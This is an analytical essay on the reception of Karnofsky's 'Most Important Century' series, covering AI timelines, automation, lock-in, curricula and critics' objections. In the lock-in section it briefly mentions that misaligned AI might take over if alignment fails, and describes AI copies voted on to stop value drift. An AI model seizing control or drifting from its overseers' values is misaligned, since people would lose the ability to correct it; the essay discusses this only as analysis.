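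Karnofsky replied later that month that much of the criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made. He had already argued in a Cold Takes post that biological anchors are for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date of transformative AI. His case required only that transformative AI be more likely than not this century, and an earlier date would strengthen it.

Jennifer Lin's objection was more damaging to this defense. In a review that won a prize in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism, Lin questioned whether the AI architectures of the time could scale to general intelligence. She also noted that nobody knew how to specify a set of designs that included a suitable one and could be searched efficiently. Without such a set, knowing how much computation evolution used does not give a reliable latest date.

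No established field of experts could resolve the question. Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes included a survey of AI researchers that implied about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, close to his own figures. But researchers who answered slightly different questions gave much later dates, which suggests that few of them had a settled view.

Later events favored Yudkowsky's view that the forecast was too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander judged that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions had held up but that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He wrote that the discussion by then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates came mainly from people who expected the current approach to AI to fail. That whole range falls before 2060, the year by which Karnofsky had given transformative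 AI a 50% chance of arriving.

Very capable AI could arrive early and still take over only part of the work of research. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, called this the weakest point in the series. If AI did half of all research work instantly, the same staff would finish the whole only twice as fast, and the explosion he described requires a much larger speedup.

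The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect a slower transition even if AI keeps improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and argue that its economic effects will unfold over decades, because people and organizations take a long time to change how they work. If they are right, this could still be a century of transformative AI, but it would be much less likely to hold several centuries' worth of change, which the strongest sense of Karnofsky's title requires.

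### Lock-in

The claim that this century is the most important of all also depends on lock-in. If later generations can undo whatever people decide this century, there is no particular reason to believe it. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky (2021) called his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He thought most of the spirit of the series would survive without lock-in, since this could still be humans' last chance to shape the transition to a world they no longer run.

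In the same post he gave more reasons why past rulers could not keep their societies fixed: new generations replaced old ones, governments could not monitor everyone, and natural disasters intervened. He thought advanced technology could remove most of these obstacles too, and that a digital society could store several copies of anything important and restore it after an unwanted change.

Competition between societies is harder to remove. The economist Robin Hanson had argued on his blog Overcoming Bias that it would continue, and that beings who worked nearly all the time would come to fill the world. Karnofsky answered that competition might end. Whoever developed PASTA a few months early could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries, the major powers might agree to divide the galaxy, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He added that if competition did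 continue, its winners might be predictable, which would also determine much of the future.

Karnofsky saw three possible outcomes: deliberate lock-in, predictable competition and an open future. He argued that if this century decides among them, it could be the most important even if the future stays open. But he also argued that an open society keeps getting chances to choose lock-in, while a society that locks itself in may never get out. On that reasoning, a future left open in 2100 could close in 2500, and the later century would then arguably be more decisive. Karnofsky's answer works only if people also find a way to keep the future open permanently, which would itself be a kind of lock-in.

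The reader who had separated the two claims about AI wrote that they had seen no particularly persuasive general argument for lock-in this century, only arguments about specific scenarios such as digital people.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) supplied the detailed treatment that Karnofsky had lacked. Its three writers argued that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. All three had ties to Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy. Lukas Finnveden worked on the paper as an intern at Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky had relied on Jess Riedel's notes and credited Carl Shulman as a major influence.

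They argue that an institution could first preserve its values by storing whole minds, human or artificial, with error correction and copies in many places. It would then have AI systems do all the work needed for its survival. These systems might change their values as they learned, so for important decisions the institution could start several fresh copies of the original, inform them in different ways, and take a majority vote. Finally, if most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up and let it defend itself, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival. Only aliens, the exhaustion of usable resources or some universe-wide physical event would then be likely to end it.

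The first step is the strongest, because copying and correcting digital information is already routine. The second depends on solving the alignment problem, which the three thought was possible with enough time and effort. If nobody solves it, they thought misaligned AI might take over instead, so failure would probably not return the world to normal. The last step assumes that one institution already dominates, which sets aside Hanson's objection.

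*AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. It allows that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals even its founders could never change, or that most people might eventually agree about what is good. It also says that the necessary technology might take more time to develop after AGI arrives. A reader can therefore accept the argument and still doubt that anyone will lock in the future before 2100.

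## How the series became introductory reading, and the objections to that

Most of the people who argued with Karnofsky about prior odds and lock-in already knew the subject well, but he also wanted to reach people who didn't. He told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy was basing very large decisions on a belief that few others held, and he thought having so few people who shared it was holding back the organization's work.

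### Interviews and a video

In the same interview, Karnofsky compared his interests to avant-garde jazz. Someone who likes Louis Armstrong may ask lifelong jazz fans what they listen to, then find that it sounds like noise. Karnofsky had started with malaria nets and kept asking whether he could help even more people, until he was thinking about digital people living near other stars. He wanted to bring others along the same route.

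The journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Karnofsky for a much broader audience on 5 October 2021. Klein was a friendly host who had donated a lot of his own money through GiveWell, and much of the conversation was about charity. In the introduction, printed in The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021), he warned listeners that the episode would "go to some very strange places". He did not know whether Karnofsky was right about the wilder predictions and said that "on some level, I have a lot of trouble believing it". He still thought such predictions were good to consider because they help people see the present more clearly.

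Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Karnofsky for the Dwarkesh Podcast followed on 3 January 2023. When an EA Forum reader asked whether it was meant for people new to effective altruism, the reply in *Holden Karnofsky interview about most important century* was that the interview might frustrate newcomers because it gave them so little context.

A video by the YouTube channel Rational Animations was a better introduction. Matthew Barnett wrote most of the script, Ajeya Cotra wrote several paragraphs, and Karnofsky reviewed it. To explain accelerating growth, the video shows a pile of gold that takes 12 hours to double, then 6 hours, then 3, then an hour and a half. The pile would in theory become infinitely large by midnight, though someone watching at 10:30 p.m. might expect only one more doubling by then.

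One EA Forum commenter had put off reading the series because they expected it to be unconvincing, and the video did not convince them either. They thought it ignored how people and governments would react and did not explain why the methods of the time should lead to general AI. They also asked what would change if this were only the 17th most important century. Another commenter answered that it would affect whether to spend charitable money now or invest it. The first commenter replied that nobody can forecast how much to save for later centuries, because there is no older humanity to learn from.

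The second commenter challenged skeptics of the methods of the time to explain why systems that could already write essays and 30 lines of code would never manage books or 10,000 lines. AI agents now write much longer programs than that, which supports the commenter's reply. The reply does not address how governments would react.

The first commenter expected transformative AI this century and was looking for a job in AI safety. They argued because they wanted to separate the real reasons for that belief from their "deference to high status figures in the movement".

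### What the courses assigned

EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group, ran an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and about 150 people took part in one round in 2021. The outline for the next round, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), includes one core reading by Karnofsky, his summary of biological anchors, which takes up 30 of the 80 minutes of core reading in the week on artificial general intelligence. Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, the 2022 version, keeps the summary as a core reading and lists Cotra's guest post on alignment as optional. Ngo, who designed the course, asked participants not to spend too much of their discussion on timelines, because most of the material didn't depend on them.

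Introductions to effective altruism used other parts of the series. In the EA Handbook, a collection of readings on the EA Forum, the chapter *5. What could the future hold?* has a part on the hinge of history with a single reading, *This Can't Go On*. The chapter's optional list, *More to explore on 'What could the future hold?'* (2022), adds *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. Neither list includes the main case against Karnofsky's side of that dispute, MacAskill's paper arguing that we probably do not live at the hinge of history.

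EA NUS, a student group at the National University of Singapore, adapted its program from a draft by the Centre for Effective Altruism and relied more heavily on Cold Takes. The group required both of those posts, Cotra's guest post, and one by Karnofsky on the state of AI forecasting, about an hour of reading.

*Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* describes a course that assigned *All Possible Views* in its first week, alongside chapters of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The course also told participants that not everyone in the field shared these views. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, put Karnofsky's definition of PASTA first in its strategy curriculum, under the question "What is AGI?"

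Several of the posts were clearly standard introductory reading from 2022 onward. The evidence is much weaker for the series as a whole, because each of these courses took only a few posts from it. Someone who read only the biological anchors post would have learned about the cost of training AI but nothing about lock-in, while *This Can't Go On* alone would have left out the case that AI could change growth in this century.

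The posts about AI have dated faster than the post about growth because forecasts of AI have changed since 2021. In February 2026 the Handbook still listed *This Can't Go On*, which bases its argument about growth on the number of atoms in the galaxy. The Handbook's AI chapter, *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*, now opens with readings by people other than Karnofsky and uses an Our World in Data article for expert views on timelines. At MIT, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) teaches forecasting through time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

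80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025), which its editors were still updating in 2026, lists the whole series fifth. The editors warn that some of the series is out of date and pick out four articles as useful. Only Cotra's guest post is from the original 2021 series. The other three are later Cold Takes posts about how AI could cause a catastrophe and which jobs might help. This selection suggests that the editors now value the blog most for its explanation of AI risk, and less for its argument about growth and the galaxy.

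### The LessWrong vote

LessWrong users vote each year on posts from the year before last, so that they can judge them with some hindsight. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports that 238 people voted. Users nominated 452 posts, and the ranking covers the 149 that received at least one written review. *This Can't Go On* came fifth, *All Possible Views* came 17th, and the introduction to the series came 124th.

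Voters could rate a post as good, important or extremely important, or vote against it. The result therefore measures how much a few hundred committed users valued a post, not whether they agreed with it or whether it persuaded anyone outside the site. It doesn't measure only importance either, since a post called "Elephant seal 2" came 38th, and the moderator who awarded the prizes refused to give it one.

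We probably can't infer much about the series from the introduction's low rank, since an introduction contains few arguments of its own. David Manheim and Anders Sandberg's paper on the upper limit of value treated the limits to growth much more carefully than Karnofsky had, yet the post presenting it came 147th. Fewer people may have read that post. But readers evidently valued a short, memorable version of the argument, which is what a critic on the EA Forum objected to.

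### The charge of vagueness

The critic published a long essay in 2023, about two years after joining a research scholars program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. New arrivals there read drafts of some of Karnofsky's posts to prepare for a discussion. The critic could not believe that so many smart people with traditional academic training were accepting such an unusual worldview on such informal arguments. The critic later saw the series recommended as a standard introduction to AI safety, and wrote that they would be embarrassed to recommend it that way if they wanted to seem a credible authority.

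Their main complaint was that Karnofsky gave no criterion for the importance of a century. He could have defined a quantity and estimated it for different centuries, or named a condition that would make any century that met it the most important, without including what might happen in this one. Instead, his first definition says that this century is the most important "due to the transition" to a world that humans no longer run. The critic thought this mixed up the definition with the argument, like calling 4 the most important number because it equals 2+2.

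This is a good objection, though Karnofsky's definition isn't meaningless. People alive in 2100 could use it to check whether humans were still the main force in world events, but not to compare the 21st century with, say, the 18th, when the industrial revolution began. MacAskill's measure, the good a person can do with a given amount of resources, does allow that comparison. But using it would have required Karnofsky to show that resources do more good now than they ever will again, which the series does not try to do.

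The critic also objected to the word "could" in "we could be in the most important century". Karnofsky gave a probability of 15 to 30%, but only in a later post and only for the claim that this is the most important century "in one sense or another". A vague claim can win agreement from people who would each reject most of the precise versions of it. Readers can also adjust its meaning to fit whichever arguments they found convincing.

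The critic thought *All Possible Views* was an example. In it, Karnofsky wrote that a view that put galactic settlement 100,000 years later than he expected was the same as his own "in the scheme of things". But 100,000 years is 1,000 centuries, and the series title refers to a single century. The critic asked whether the argument needed galactic settlement. If it did, the date should matter, and if it didn't, the critic wondered why Karnofsky spent so long on it.

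Karnofsky had answered this fairly clearly in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He treats the possibility of a galactic civilization as a first claim, separate from his later claims about timing. *All Possible Views* covers only the first claim, so it doesn't need to single out a century. The answer to the critic's question depends on what "most important" means in the series title. Galactic settlement is necessary for this century to be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, but not for it to be the most important for humans. Karnofsky could have prevented some confusion by saying so at the start.

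The critic also objected to how Karnofsky dealt with the low starting odds of living in such a special time. Karnofsky wrote that people should be open to very disruptive changes over several decades, and that rough forecasts of AI could therefore be credible. The critic replied that if a date is very hard to predict, it might also be much later than the forecast, and that a forecaster needs strong evidence to rule that out.

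That is true, but the critic went too far in suggesting that Karnofsky offered only a sense of strangeness instead of a starting probability. He had used the report on semi-informative priors in forecasting transformative AI. As the critic acknowledged, he had also put the starting probability of the title claim below 1 in 10,000,000, and had said that the argument from this low probability was close to his main past reason for doubting the claim. But readers did have to work out for themselves how the evidence raised that probability to his estimate of 15 to 30%.

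### Style and deference

Karnofsky often called his own claims "wild" or "wacky". The critic saw this as a familiar way to disarm skeptics, because people who have been warned that an idea will sound crazy feel less free to reject it for that reason. Calling the claims wild also makes believing them more exciting than doubting them. The critic suspected that young effective altruists looking for meaning accepted the claims partly because they wanted to be living in the most important century. Vivid details could add to the effect, since each one makes a story feel more plausible even though it lowers the probability that the whole story is true.

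Karnofsky had allowed for that last problem when he multiplied his probabilities together in his supplement on the meaning of the phrase. The critic's objection to the title was stronger. Karnofsky did not want readers to take the title too literally, yet he kept using the phrase in the titles of practical advice to governments. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023) includes his post on what AI companies could do "to help with the most important century" among its readings. The critic thought that using the phrase this way let Karnofsky make the strong claim without having to defend it.

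The critic declined to say which step of the argument is false, though readers might reasonably ask, and used a point from Philip Trammell to explain why. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each one independently convinces nine readers in ten. Only about 35% of readers will accept all ten. But any skeptic who names the step they reject will find that 90% of readers accept it. Believers can then feel secure because they can answer each skeptic, even though most readers reject the argument as a whole.

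The example shows why widespread disagreement deserves some weight even when each objection looks weak, but it doesn't show that the argument fails. It is also less of a problem for a claim that Karnofsky thought was probably false if taken literally.

The critic also did not list errors because someone has to make a vague argument precise before attacking it in detail, as MacAskill had to do with Parfit's remark about the hinge of history. Few people will do that work for an argument they find unconvincing, so the lack of criticism can look like approval. The argument gains standing because people keep repeating it.

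It is hard to say this happened to the series as a whole. Forum readers had attacked its growth calculation in detail, and Garfinkel and others had pressed Karnofsky on his place in history. But these were mostly confident people with time to argue, and the critic was worried about newcomers who read the series because admirers of a respected and powerful figure recommended it. The evidence that newcomers defer is anecdotal, though the commenter who wanted to separate reasons from deference had described the same problem from personal experience.

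### The dispute over "rigour"

The essay opened by quoting Karnofsky as "critically examining" strange possibilities with "as much rigour as possible", and it called this description of the series almost ridiculous. A commenter objected that this was a serious misquotation, arguing that Karnofsky had not claimed in that passage that the posts were as rigorous as possible, and that nobody should expect that from blog posts. Another reader had already taken the essay to mean that Karnofsky had made this claim.

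The critic stood by the paraphrase. In their reading, Karnofsky said he had learned to examine such ideas as rigorously as possible and had put a lot of work into this one. They took him to imply that he had examined this idea rigorously, which is different from claiming that his posts were rigorous. They added that Karnofsky wanted credit for years of careful thought but also wanted readers to excuse any gaps because these were only blog posts.

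The commenter was right about the quotation. The critic joined phrases about Karnofsky's habits of thought to his description of the series, and someone who demands precision should not mislead readers about what another person said. The critic also quoted from the combined PDF without saying which post each passage came from, and declined to go back and find out. But the complaint about a missing criterion does not depend on this quotation.

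Karnofsky's own account of the project is a better defense. He told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy had written its technical reports so that skeptics could examine its reasoning, and that the series was for people who found the reports too dense. On this account, a reader who wants rigor should go to the reports. The defense works less well for a course that assigns the summary without the report.

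Readers responded politely to the essay. One thanked the critic and was surprised that a text becoming foundational had received so little critical examination. The reader also worried that the essay's "community" tag would hide it from many people. But the critic had chosen that tag, and another reader thought it fit because so much of the essay was about the community's intellectual standards. Open Philanthropy, among other organizations, had supported the critic at various points while the essay was being prepared.

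### A less welcome essay

In July 2022, an earlier critic entered a blogging competition with an essay arguing that every century since the Enlightenment has been the most important so far, because each builds on the last and people can always change course. The critic argued that calling this century the most important of all time means prophesying that nothing more significant can happen later, which shows a lack of imagination.

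This overlooks lock-in, Karnofsky's reason for thinking that people in later centuries might be unable to change course. It is reasonable to doubt that lock-in will happen, but the essay did not argue that it won't.

One commenter suggested dropping the phrase "most important" and saying instead that humanity is passing through a short, dangerous bottleneck, after which it will be much safer. The commenter added that predicting safety for trillions of years afterward requires a leap. This version is clearer than Karnofsky's title and gives critics a specific claim to dispute, but it leaves out the possibility that a safe future might be locked into bad values.

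Other readers downvoted the essay without comment. Another commenter strongly upvoted it, while admitting that Karnofsky's case was more compelling, and asked people to explain their objections or abstain. The commenter thought the comparison with Karnofsky was unfair because he worked on these questions full-time and had many knowledgeable people to check his drafts. The commenter argued that new criticism might need several public drafts before it was any good, and that silent downvotes would prevent that.

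The commenter blamed the essay's unkind tone for some of the downvotes, and also thought its arguments were too weak to support its conclusions. They did not say which arguments, because explaining properly would have taken too much time. Many people who downvoted without commenting presumably lacked the time too. They may have disliked the essay because it was weak, so their downvotes are poor evidence that they were protecting Karnofsky from criticism.

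### Karnofsky's later statements

In 2021, readers had reason to check Karnofsky's beliefs because they guided grants. By the time Clearer Thinking released its interview *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025) on 28 August, he worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He was helping the company prepare for the advanced AI it was trying to build, and his work included the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it should handle the risks of more capable models. The interview covered several topics from the old disputes, including whether today's growth can last and whether a swarm of AI systems could speed up research.

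In a later interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky spoke of "maybe humanity's most important event ever". His advice had changed more than his view of the stakes. He had ended the series in 2021 with a call to vigilance rather than action. In the interview, he said people no longer needed to be theorists, mathematicians or policy specialists to help, and there was probably a way to use whatever skills they had.
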